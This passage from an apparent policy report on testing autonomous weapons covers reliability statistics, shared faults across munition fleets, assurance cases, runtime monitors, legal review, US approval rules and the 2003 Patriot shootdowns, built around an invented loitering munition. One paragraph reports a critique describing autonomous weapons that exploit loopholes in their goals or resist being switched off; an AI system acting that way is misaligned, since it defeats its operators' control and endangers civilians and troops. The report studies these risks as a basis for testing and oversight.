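*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if testers ran them on the same version of the software. Suppose the munition makes 100 clean attacks, the manufacturer updates the recogniser, and the new version makes 49 more. The total is 149, but the new version's 49 attacks support a limit of only about 6%. The earlier results are excluded even if the update was meant as an improvement. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, and that engineers can gain confidence in a repair only by running the software for a long time afterwards.

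Zhao and colleagues' method lets an assessor carry over some evidence from the old version if the assessor can justify a belief about how the old and new failure rates are related, for example that the new one is probably no higher. Such a belief is reasonable when engineers have changed one written rule and can trace the effects. It is much harder to justify for a retrained recogniser, because retraining can change how it labels any object.

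The software can also become out of date without changing. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the example of an army that changes its uniforms during a war, so that a system trained on the old ones recognises soldiers less reliably. A clean test record from before the change would still be accurate for the old uniforms, but it would not show how the weapon performs against the new ones.

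### One fault in every copy

Armies buy munitions in large numbers, and every copy normally runs the same software. The average error rate does not show whether errors will be scattered or happen all at once. Two fleets of 1,000 munitions, in which every munition makes one attack on the same day, could both have an average error rate of 1%. In one fleet, each munition has a separate 1% chance of choosing the wrong target. In the other, all the munitions share a fault that appears on 1% of days, perhaps under a particular kind of light, and makes every one of them choose wrongly.

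| Result on one day | 1,000 independent munitions | 1,000 munitions with one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong attacks | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no wrong attacks | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance of more than 20 | Less than 1 in 500 | 1% |
| Chance of 1,000 | Practically zero | 1% |

The two fleets have the same average risk, but the independent fleet produces a steady number of errors that planners can allow for. The other makes no errors for months, which may encourage the army to use it more widely, and then attacks 1,000 wrong targets in a day.

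A real fleet would fall between these extremes, because munitions over different valleys encounter different scenes. But they may all fly in the same weather, against the same new model of vehicle, with the same error in their map data. Scharre warns that a flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to be present in all others of its type, which could cause "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack friendly forces at once. Soldiers' mistakes vary more, but soldiers can still make the same one, for instance if a headquarters sends every unit the same wrong coordinates.

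Shared faults also weaken the evidence from testing. If testers launched 149 munitions from the second fleet on a single day, they would have a 99% chance of a clean record. If they launched one munition on each of 149 separate days, the chance would be 22%. Testing more copies at once is therefore a poor substitute for testing on more occasions. Likewise, Butler and Finelli's 10,000 copies shorten testing only if they receive different inputs.

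An army might try to reduce mistaken attacks by using two recognisers from different companies and attacking only when both label an object as a target. If each mistook 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about only one vehicle in 10,000. But some scenes are difficult for any recogniser. Suppose all the errors occur in the hardest 5% of scenes, where each recogniser is wrong 20% of the time. Each still has an overall error rate of 1%, but even if their errors are independent within those scenes, both are wrong in 5% × 20% × 20%, or 0.2%, of cases. That is 20 times the earlier figure.

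Littlewood and Strigini explain the failures of separately written programs in this way. They report experiments in which using several programs improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Butler and Finelli add that experiments cannot confirm independence at very low failure rates, because that would require the same impossibly long tests. A second recogniser is still worth having, but testers should measure how often the two fail together instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

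The damage from a shared fault depends on how many munitions a unit launches before anyone notices it. If the unit launches 40 of the invented munitions at once and they share a fault, they may attack 40 wrong targets, because the crew cannot recall them. Launching four and inspecting the results before launching more may limit the number to four. This precaution works only if somebody can see what the munitions hit, and it gives up much of the speed that makes a large attack attractive.

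### Whether adequate testing is possible

Some critics conclude that nobody can test these weapons adequately. Colijn and Podar argue that even a rigorously tested system may behave unpredictably in real conditions, because people do not understand its inner workings, its accuracy declines as the world changes, and "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) makes a related case about AI agents in military headquarters, finding that they challenge eight assumptions behind established test methods, including that testers can specify what the system should do and that its behaviour stays stable. The paper infers these problems from the systems' properties rather than from operational trials.

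Colijn and Podar's argument is strongest on changing conditions and unlisted hazards. They also describe weapons that adapt during a mission, exploit loopholes in their goals or resist being switched off, but these dangers depend on the design. For example, a munition whose recogniser is fixed before launch cannot learn new behaviour during a 30-minute flight. Their scenarios are also imagined, so they don't show how often such failures would happen.

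"Adequately" must also be defined with a number. A well-funded trial could establish a 2% limit on open farmland, but a limit of one in a million would take about 3 million clean attacks. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that readers had credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can establish, when they had meant that the limit varies with the system, the evidence and the money available. They had also observed in 1993 that armed forces often accept lower safety standards than civil users do, because a simpler and safer weapon may leave its users more exposed to the enemy. That may justify accepting more risk to soldiers who benefit from the weapon, but it is a weaker reason for putting civilians who do not benefit at more risk.

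A common reply to the critics is that the weapon should be used only in conditions that testers have covered. In *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, Davidovic and Regan accept that results from one environment are a poor guide to another. They recommend a clearly defined operating envelope and new tests when the environment changes. Waymo similarly limits its cars to urban roads it has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Restricting use this way greatly reduces the conditions that testers have to cover, and it may be enough for a weapon used at sea or over empty ground.

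The reply is weaker where the army cannot control or observe the conditions in which the weapon operates. Waymo can keep its cars out of a district it hasn't mapped, but an army cannot stop the enemy from driving into a village. Davidovic and Regan acknowledge that it is often difficult to tell when a system has entered the wrong environment. The envelope may also fail to rule out conditions in which the weapon would malfunction. If the F-22's testers had written an envelope, it would probably not have ruled out crossing the International Date Line.

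### Adding earlier evidence

Another reply is that engineers have evidence besides trials, including simulations, checks of the code and experience with similar weapons. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this evidence with test results while adding as few assumptions as possible.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete starting distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify one. Zhao and colleagues need only a partial statement, such as "we are 80% confident that the rate is at most 0.5%". Many distributions fit that statement, and their method finds the one that leads to the lowest final confidence. If the trials produce no failures, the worst case places the 80% exactly at 0.5% and the remaining 20% just above the limit, where a bad weapon is hardest to tell from a good one. The final confidence that the rate is within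 the limit is then at least:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Here θ is the starting confidence, ε is the rate that confidence refers to, p is the limit, and n is the number of clean attacks. The table shows how many clean attacks the invented munition needs to reach a final confidence of 95% in the 2% limit if ε is 0.5%.

| Starting confidence that the rate is at most 0.5% | Clean attacks needed |
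|---|---|
| 50% | 194 |
| 80% | 103 |
| 90% | 50 |
| 95% | 0 |

Good earlier evidence can therefore save a lot of testing. The figure of 194 exceeds the standard 149 because the two methods define confidence differently. Bayesian confidence is the probability that the munition meets the limit, which is closer to what a commander wants to know.

The last row also shows the danger, since an army that starts out confident enough needs no trials. The argument then depends entirely on whether that confidence is justified. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it partly on simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that stops the car safely. Engineers could thoroughly verify a similar subsystem that keeps the munition inside its area and time limit. But no simple subsystem can establish whether a vehicle is a tank or a tractor, which is the judgement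 most in doubt.

Experience with similar products is weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an assessor with no other knowledge should expect the next product to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Nine successes out of nine would give 91%. Few manufacturers have made nine camera-guided autonomous weapons with known wrong-target rates, and there is no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

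A cautious calculation does not make up for poor records either. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides whether a driverless car should intervene to avoid danger, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They found that if the log records failures but not which kind, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to use the data conservatively. This is another reason to count the munition's missed tanks and wrong attacks separately.

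Like the zero-failure formula, the basic Bayesian bound assumes a constant failure rate. If the fighting moves from farmland into a town, starting with 90% confidence and adding 50 clean attacks on farmland gives no assurance about the failure rate there.

### Comparing the weapon with people

The remaining reply is that a weapon need only do better than the people who would otherwise choose the targets. Davidovic and Regan recommend judging AI weapons against the available alternatives in each environment where an army might use them. This standard is sensible because refusing a weapon that errs in 1% of attacks would lead to more deaths if the soldiers replacing it erred in 3%.

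The comparison requires an error rate for people, which is hard to obtain even for driving. The IIHS researchers compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles, but first they had to make the crash reports comparable. People leave about half of all crashes unreported, whereas driverless-car companies had to report even minor scrapes. The researchers judged that people would probably have reported to the police only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. Only Waymo supplied its mileage, so they could not calculate crash rates for the other companies.

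Armies may investigate an attack that kills civilians, but they rarely count how often soldiers see a civilian vehicle and correctly leave it alone. Without that count, an army cannot calculate soldiers' error rate from their known mistakes. It could measure the rate in a trial by showing crews images from the munition's own camera and asking them to choose targets, but those crews would not be exhausted or afraid, as they might be in combat.

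Knowing how often human crews choose the wrong target would set the error rate the munition has to beat, but it would not reduce the testing needed to show that it does. If crews chose wrongly in 1% of attacks, the munition would need 299 attacks without a wrong target to show with 95% confidence that its error rate was lower. The army would need that evidence for each setting where it wanted to make the claim. Even with a lower average error rate than the crews, the munition could have a greater risk of making many wrong attacks on the same day.

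Soldiers working alone may be the wrong comparison. Scharre instead compares autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones that use the same sensors and software. If the army can keep a radio link to the munition, it should also test a semi-autonomous version, because an operator who sees the first few bad choices can refuse the rest.

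## Deciding whether to field the weapon, and when to test it again

Officials who decide whether an army may use an autonomous weapon never have complete proof that it will choose the right targets. They have some live trials, many simulations, tests on stored images and checks of the code. They need to see how this evidence fits together and which parts of the conclusion it supports only weakly.

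### An assurance case for the invented munition

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers in the nuclear, railway and offshore oil industries have written them for decades, usually calling them safety cases. The writer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each. The writer must also explain why the evidence supports the claim. A team can record on a checklist that it made 320 test attacks, but in an assurance case it must explain why attacks on those farms are a good guide to attacks on other farms.

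Suppose testers make 320 live attacks with version 7 of the invented munition's software, on many farms over many days. Two of the attacks go wrong, both involving inflatable decoys. The main claim is that version 7 is acceptable for attacking enemy tanks on open farmland, within its operating envelope.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2% of attacks hit wrong targets | 2 wrong in 320 live attacks, enough for 95% confidence | All the attacks took place between March and June |
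| At most 0.5% hit civilian or friendly vehicles | None in 320 live attacks, which supports a limit of only 0.9%; captive flights and simulations | The rest of the claim depends on tests without a real dive |
| Attacks stay inside the set area and time | Mathematical check of the code that enforces both; 40 flights with staged failures | A false navigation signal could mislead that code |
| Crews launch only when the conditions are met | 60 launches by ordinary soldiers, 57 of them with every check done | Three crews used old reports of friendly positions |

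Because of when the trials were held, none included a combine harvester, so this evidence doesn't show whether the weapon would mistake one for a target. Harvesters come into the fields in July, and many have a long unloading pipe that might look like a gun from some angles.

The army could borrow harvesters and test the weapon against them, forbid launches during the harvest, or accept the risk, in which case a named official should sign for it. Testing might provide less evidence than it appears to. Suppose the army made 100 captive passes over each of six harvesters without a mistake. If the recogniser either always or never misidentifies a particular harvester, those 600 passes amount to only six independent results. They would still be consistent with the recogniser misidentifying more than a third of all harvesters.

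People who write assurance cases usually want the system approved, so they are prone to collecting evidence for a conclusion they already hold. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared it had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe anyway.

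Assigning a separate team to find faults in the argument gives some protection. So does keeping unresolved doubts in the document, where the officials who sign it will see them, though neither measure helps with a danger that nobody has thought of.

### Approving one task at a time

Officials can approve the weapon only for particular tasks, much as an air force lets a pilot fly one type of aircraft but not another.

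| Task for the invented munition | Main evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a tank at a position that a soldier has just confirmed | Accurate dives; correct labels at short range | Approve |
| Search open farmland for tanks, March to June | 320 live attacks | Approve if officials accept the doubt about the 0.5% limit |
| Do the same during the harvest | No trials with harvesters | Refuse for now |
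| Search near a town | High expected share of wrong "tank" labels | Refuse |

The task at the top of the table requires much less evidence about how well the recogniser works, because a person has already picked the target. If the munition looks only inside a circle 100 metres across, it searches about 1/2,500 of its usual 20 square kilometres and encounters far fewer objects that it might mistake for a tank. An army could field it for that task while continuing to test the wider search.

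This approach has drawbacks. Each new setting needs its own trials, and a recogniser may fail in a setting that looks only slightly different to a person. Separate approvals for dust and for a low sun also do not cover a low sun in dusty air, because good results in each condition do not show how the weapon performs in both at once.

Soldiers may also ignore the limits. A unit losing a battle beside a village in July will be tempted to launch a munition that still flies well there. Training and orders help, and engineers can build some limits into the weapon.

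### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a separate on-board check that blocks or stops an action outside set limits. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system, for example, compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it takes control and pulls up. It works regardless of why the aircraft is heading for the ground, and it has saved several pilots.

A monitor can replace some of the proof that testers would otherwise need. Engineers cannot prove that a recogniser with millions of weights will never lead the invented munition to dive outside its area. But they may be able to prove that a few hundred lines of ordinary code will always block such a dive. Before each attack, the monitor would:

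1. read the munition's position and the position of the proposed target;
2. add the largest likely error, say 30 metres;
3. check that the target is inside the area even with that error;
4. check that the 12-second dive would end before the time limit;
5. release the dive only if both checks succeed.

The 30-metre margin shrinks the usable area from 20 to about 19.5 square kilometres. In return, officials no longer have to estimate from trials how often the main software breaks the boundary, but they do have to trust the monitor's code, its connection to the controls and the position it receives. If the monitor and the main software use the same satellite receiver, a false signal will give both the wrong position, so the monitor needs an independent position check.

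No comparably simple code can tell whether the target is a tank. A monitor that judges targets needs its own camera and recognition software, so mud, odd angles or a vehicle missing from the training images can mislead it just as they can mislead the recogniser. As the earlier example of two recognisers showed, a second check helps much less when both tend to fail in the same hard scenes.

Even a crude check on size can help. Suppose a recogniser mislabels 200 civilian vehicles as tanks in tests on stored images. A monitor that rejects anything much shorter or longer than a tank might block 150 of them, mostly cars and buses. It would still pass the other 50, mainly excavators, lorries and farm machines that are about the size of a tank, and it would also pass a friendly tank.

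It is fairly safe for a monitor to block an attack by this munition, which can resume its search or end its flight. But if a monitor wrongly stops a ship's gun from firing at an incoming missile, the missile could sink the ship. Officials therefore need to know how often a monitor blocks correct attacks, especially if crews can switch it off when it annoys them.

### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires legal review of autonomous weapons as part of their approval.

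Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective. For an unguided bomb, the scatter of test drops goes a long way towards answering the last question. For the invented munition, lawyers need evidence about its choice of targets:

- the wrong-target rate in each setting, with the number of attacks and the upper limit they support;
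- a list of what the munition wrongly attacked, because a wreck and a full bus are very different in law;
- the conditions that nobody tested;
- what the munition does when it loses its position or cannot classify an object;
- how often ordinary crews launched it outside the permitted conditions.

Testers can supply these facts, but lawyers have to decide whether a 2% error rate is lawful. The treaty doesn't specify an acceptable rate, so they have to judge the weapon in its expected use.

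A single review before purchase suits a weapon whose effects stay much the same, but the invented munition's effects depend on where an army uses it. As the base-rate example showed, a recogniser whose "tank" labels are nearly always correct in a balanced test can be mostly wrong near a town. A lawyer could reasonably accept the munition for empty farmland but consider it indiscriminate near the town. A software update could also change that judgement without visibly changing the weapon.

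Reviewers have always considered a weapon's normal expected use, without trying to foresee every misuse. A soldier can fire a lawful rifle at a civilian, and other rules deal with that. But an autonomous weapon makes part of the choice of target, so that part falls within the review. If Sari is right that some of the legal duty to verify a target continues after launch, reviewers also have to judge how well the munition does the verification.

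A workable legal opinion would state which version of the weapon, which tasks and which conditions it covers, and which changes would require a new review. Lawyers also need to be involved while engineers can still change the design, and again when the trial results arrive.

### Who approves an American autonomous weapon

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a page-long flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to guide programmes through them, but no major new limits on development.

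A weapon needs senior approval twice unless it is in an exempt category. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence policy act, sets out who gives that approval.

| Stage | Officials who must approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
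| Before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

The approving officials can examine only a design and a test plan before development, but by the time they decide on fielding they can examine test results, training and the final legal review. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves neither step, and the Under Secretary who oversees developmental testing approves only the start of development. Test officials therefore influence the fielding decision only through their evidence and oversight.

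The approving officials must also judge whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, this phrase has no agreed definition, and American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. Testers can measure whether crews understand the munition's limits, but they cannot measure whether that understanding is "appropriate".

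The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. By law, the Pentagon must now tell Congress's defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason for it, the weapon it covers and its expected duration. The Pentagon must also report each year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Basumallik and colleagues found a gap in these rules, which don't require the Pentagon to send an update if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

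The Pentagon has been largely unwilling to discuss which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). So the public cannot tell how much test evidence the officials demand, or whether they have ever refused a weapon.

### The 2026 revision and the case for speed

The White House ordered an update to the directive in June, but it still appears to be unpublished, so any changes to the testing rules are unknown. The June memorandum itself gave officials until early October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and it asked for plans that include an AI test range if money is available. It also orders agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which would at least prevent an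 untested update to a weapon from going unnoticed.

Senator Gallego's letter of 12 June also warned that an ally might withdraw American rights to use its bases or airspace if a hastily fielded weapon attacked friendly troops or local civilians. That would give an enemy a reason to manipulate the weapon into such an attack. He asked whether the Pentagon had studied this risk and whether its autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He had received no reply about a week later, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

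A Pentagon official told the outlet that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. That seems to conflict with the directive's text, which sets out how to approve fully autonomous weapons. The difference matters for testing because an army could tolerate a weaker target recogniser if a person checked every target.

There is also a serious argument for faster fielding. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in January that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new inventions can make a policy outdated within six months, and that the United States has to respond to what its adversaries introduce. Suppose a full retest of the invented munition takes six months and the enemy changes its camouflage every two months. Each approval would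 then cover camouflage the enemy had already abandoned, and soldiers would have gone without the weapon during the retest.

But this is mostly an argument for faster testing. An army can keep a range ready, agree on test plans in advance and rerun thousands of stored cases overnight. Running fewer live attacks also saves time, but officials then know less about the error rate. Michael Horowitz, who led the work on the 2023 text, is less worried about a revision because he trusts the military to put reliability first. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that work, but that interest is weaker where the likely victims of a failure are civilians. Without published reviews, outsiders cannot check whether his trust is justified.

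### Changes to the test organisations

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. He said a review had found redundant work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

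These cuts leave a smaller office, which can examine fewer test plans and send fewer people to watch trials. Cheap autonomous munitions might be among the first programmes to lose its attention. The cuts do not prove that testing has become worse, because the services run most operational tests themselves.

Congress may give the same office more to do. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the directive's review process into law and make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies. The draft would also require weapons to record how they selected targets, and would create a repository of failures and near misses, the Arms Control Association reports. The House version was less detailed and would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy.

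House and Senate negotiators released a combined bill on 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on deputy directors for the operational test office, regional test hubs, and an alternative test pathway for some programmes.

The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Hegseth announced it on 30 September as an answer to a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. Each service will set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

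An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November sets a goal of nominating a commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and having a first working capability by 1 October. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, writes that a new command like this needs authority from Congress. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has without new legislation.

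The mission statement she quotes stresses rapid building, adaptation and low cost but does not mention testing. The command is also to have "service-like authorities". If it buys weapons as a service does, it will need an independent test agency like the ones the services have. Otherwise, the people under pressure to field drones quickly may end up judging them.

### What calls for a new test

Approval covers a particular version of a weapon in particular conditions, and both can change. The 2023 directive requires a new senior review if an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to create fundamentally different risks. Smaller changes still require testing.

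| What changes | Example for the invented munition | Where testers might start |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The manufacturer retrains the recogniser | The independent image set, then new live attacks |
| Sensor | A new camera replaces one that is out of production | Captive flights over known vehicles |
| Region | The army moves from flat farmland to terraced hills | Images and captive flights from similar hills |
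| Enemy behaviour | Tank crews fit metal cages over their turrets | Captive flights over tanks and lorries with cages |
| Results in service | More flights end without an attack | A search for the cause |

The size of the retest should depend on what the change could affect. If engineers correct one line of code that displays the battery level, and can show that nothing else uses it, they need few new flights. If they retrain the model that selects targets, most of the old evidence about target choice no longer applies.

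A manufacturer has an incentive to describe changes as minor. Even honest descriptions can mislead, because ten small updates may add up to a very different weapon. Testers should compare each new version with both the previous version and the last one that went through full trials.

### Regression tests

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. The directive calls for regression tests of critical safety features after software changes, with automated tools where feasible.

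For the invented munition, testers run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 stored cases and compare them one by one:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,550 | 150 |
| Old version wrong | 250 | 50 |

The new version gets 9,800 cases right, compared with 9,700 for the old one. But it also makes 150 mistakes that the old version did not. If it mistakes a bus for a tank in 40 of those cases, the army should reject the update despite the better score.

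Testers should add every failure from trials and service to the stored cases, and keep some cases hidden from the developers, as they do with the independent image set. Even a good collection can show only that an update has brought back a known fault. A new fault may appear only in scenes that nobody has stored, so a retrained recogniser still needs fresh trials.

### Monitoring in service and returning to an earlier version

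Once a weapon is in use, its results can show that conditions have changed. Such changes are hard to detect with the invented munition because it has no radio link in flight and destroys itself when it attacks. Soldiers or drones have to inspect what it hit, which may be impossible behind enemy lines. The army can recover recordings from munitions that land without attacking, but these are unrepresentative because they leave out every flight in which the software's confidence was high enough to trigger an attack.

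Suppose inspectors can identify the target in 50 attacks a month. In trials, about 0.6% of attacks were on the wrong target. The army wants to suspend the munition if that rate rises to, say, 6%, but not because of one unlucky month.

| Suspend after | Chance of a false alarm in a month at 0.6% | Chance of an alarm in a month at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more wrong attacks | 4% | 81% |
| 3 or more wrong attacks | 0.3% | 58% |

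With the stricter rule, the army detects the problem sooner but has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm over a year. Under either rule, it learns of the problem only after the munition has attacked several wrong targets. The army should investigate even a single attack on a bus immediately, whatever the monthly count.

Other signs may appear earlier. If the recogniser's labels changed during 12% of flights in the trials but change during 30% of recorded flights in service, the objects or conditions in service probably differ from those in the trials. The increase does not prove that the recogniser is choosing worse targets, and the rate can stay steady even when it consistently mistakes a harvester for a target with high confidence.

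If the trouble began with a software update, the army can return to an earlier version. Suppose 600 of its 1,000 munitions have version 8 when inspectors start to find destroyed tractors. The army can launch only the other 400 while it reloads version 7 onto the 600. It can do this only if it has kept version 7, knows which version each munition carries, and has checked that the old software still works with any new camera or map data.

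Going back to version 7 also restores the faults that the update was meant to fix, and it doesn't help if the cause lies outside the software. If the munition destroyed the tractors because farmers had started working in fields that were empty during the trials, version 7 may attack tractors too. The army would then have to narrow the permitted area or stop launching until testers had tried the munition among working farm machines.

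## What a commander can know about failures in advance

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 Hornet, killing three airmen. Soldiers launched the missile that hit the Tornado, but they relied on the software's label for the aircraft and had learned little in training about when that label might be wrong.

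### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The batteries' task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

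But coalition forces flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days of the Iraq war, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. Patriot ran largely automatically, and the army had trained its crews to trust the software. The board thought this approach suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. With about 60 batteries operating, there may have been millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. By 2005, Pentagon testers held that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators that presented it with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

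The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles available worldwide, not just the known Iraqi threat, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The battery sent an electronic challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

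The Tornado's airmen didn't know that their IFF equipment had failed, probably because some power failures triggered no cockpit warning. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery reached its headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and saw little of the wider air picture. It also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The British inquiry found that if the battery's crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But their training had concentrated on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms.

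*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported US Central Command's conclusion that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and had followed the existing procedures and rules. In the April incident, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the Hornet for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Agreement among three groups is weaker evidence if they all rely on similar radars and software.

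The rate of friendly-fire mistakes depends on whether the two mistakes are divided by engagements or by sorties. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who later wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017), put the rate at 18% of engagements and called it unacceptable. That is two aircraft out of 11 engagements, the other nine being missiles. Divided by sorties, the rate is about one in 20,000. A commander needs the first rate to decide whether to trust the next "missile" label, and the second to plan a month of flights past Patriot batteries.

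Planners could have foreseen some of the danger. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted IFF system had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly. The missile criteria were written rules, so engineers could have worked out which friendly flight paths matched them. As an invented example, suppose one aircraft in 1,000 fails to answer an IFF challenge, and one in 20 of those descends in a way that matches the criteria. Across 41,000 sorties, that would produce about two false "missile" labels.

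People have drawn different lessons from the shootdowns. The army's air-defence chief, Major General Michael Vane, worried about a "lack of vigilance" among crews and asked for a study, which began in early 2004, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how the army bought the software, arguing that its developers were too disconnected from the soldiers who would use it. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. The British findings suggest vigilance alone would not have been enough, because an alert crew would still have needed to know that a descending jet with a failed transponder could look like a missile.

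The same kind of mistake happened again on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg identified an American F/A-18 as an anti-ship cruise missile and shot it down during an attack by Houthi forces from Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a Navy investigation that found a series of problems leading up to the shot.

### Three kinds of knowledge

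A commander might want to know how often a weapon errs, under which conditions it errs, and what it will do next.

| Question | Patriot in 2003 | The invented munition |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it err? | 2 of 11 engagements, known only afterwards | 2 of 320 test attacks |
| Under which conditions? | A descending aircraft that doesn't answer IFF | Inflatable decoys are present |
| What will it do next? | Will it label this Tornado a missile? | Will it attack the object behind that barn? |

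Testing can estimate how often a munition will attack the wrong target in conditions like those in the trials. If the true rate is 0.6%, a commander who expects 50 attacks has about a 26% chance of at least one wrong one. This helps with planning, but it doesn't show which attack will go wrong, and the rate may change if the mix of surroundings changes.

Knowing what a weapon tends to mistake for a target is often more useful than knowing how accurately it identifies real ones, because a commander can act on it. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, imagines a loitering munition that identifies armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but also mistakes one in ten school buses for them. If it detected 20 school buses, it would mislabel two on average. A commander who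 knew only the 99% figure might launch it beside a school at noon.

Trumbull suggests launching at night, when children are unlikely to be on the buses, keeping the munition at least 500 feet from schools, and using a smaller warhead where civilians may be near a real target. These precautions are sensible, but if the testers measured the 99% and 10% figures in daylight, a night launch takes the munition outside its tested conditions. It might then mistake more buses for targets, or start to mistake something else for one. Any precaution that changes the weapon's sensor input therefore needs its own test.

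Testing can seldom answer the third question. The munition's software is fixed before launch, so the same images in the same order should normally produce the same choice. But nobody has the images the munition will capture until it flies, and the software may label similar ones differently.

An army can sometimes learn more about likely failures before a launch. It could fly a scout drone with the same camera over the area and run the images through the munition's recogniser. If the recogniser labelled a tractor as a tank, the commander would have a specific reason not to launch. If it made no mistakes, that would be weaker evidence in favour of launching, because the munition would arrive later and from another direction. The commander could also shrink the search area until it held only one vehicle that somebody had already identified. The munition's choice would then be much easier to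 predict, mainly because a person would have done most of the target selection.

### Predicting a weapon and understanding it

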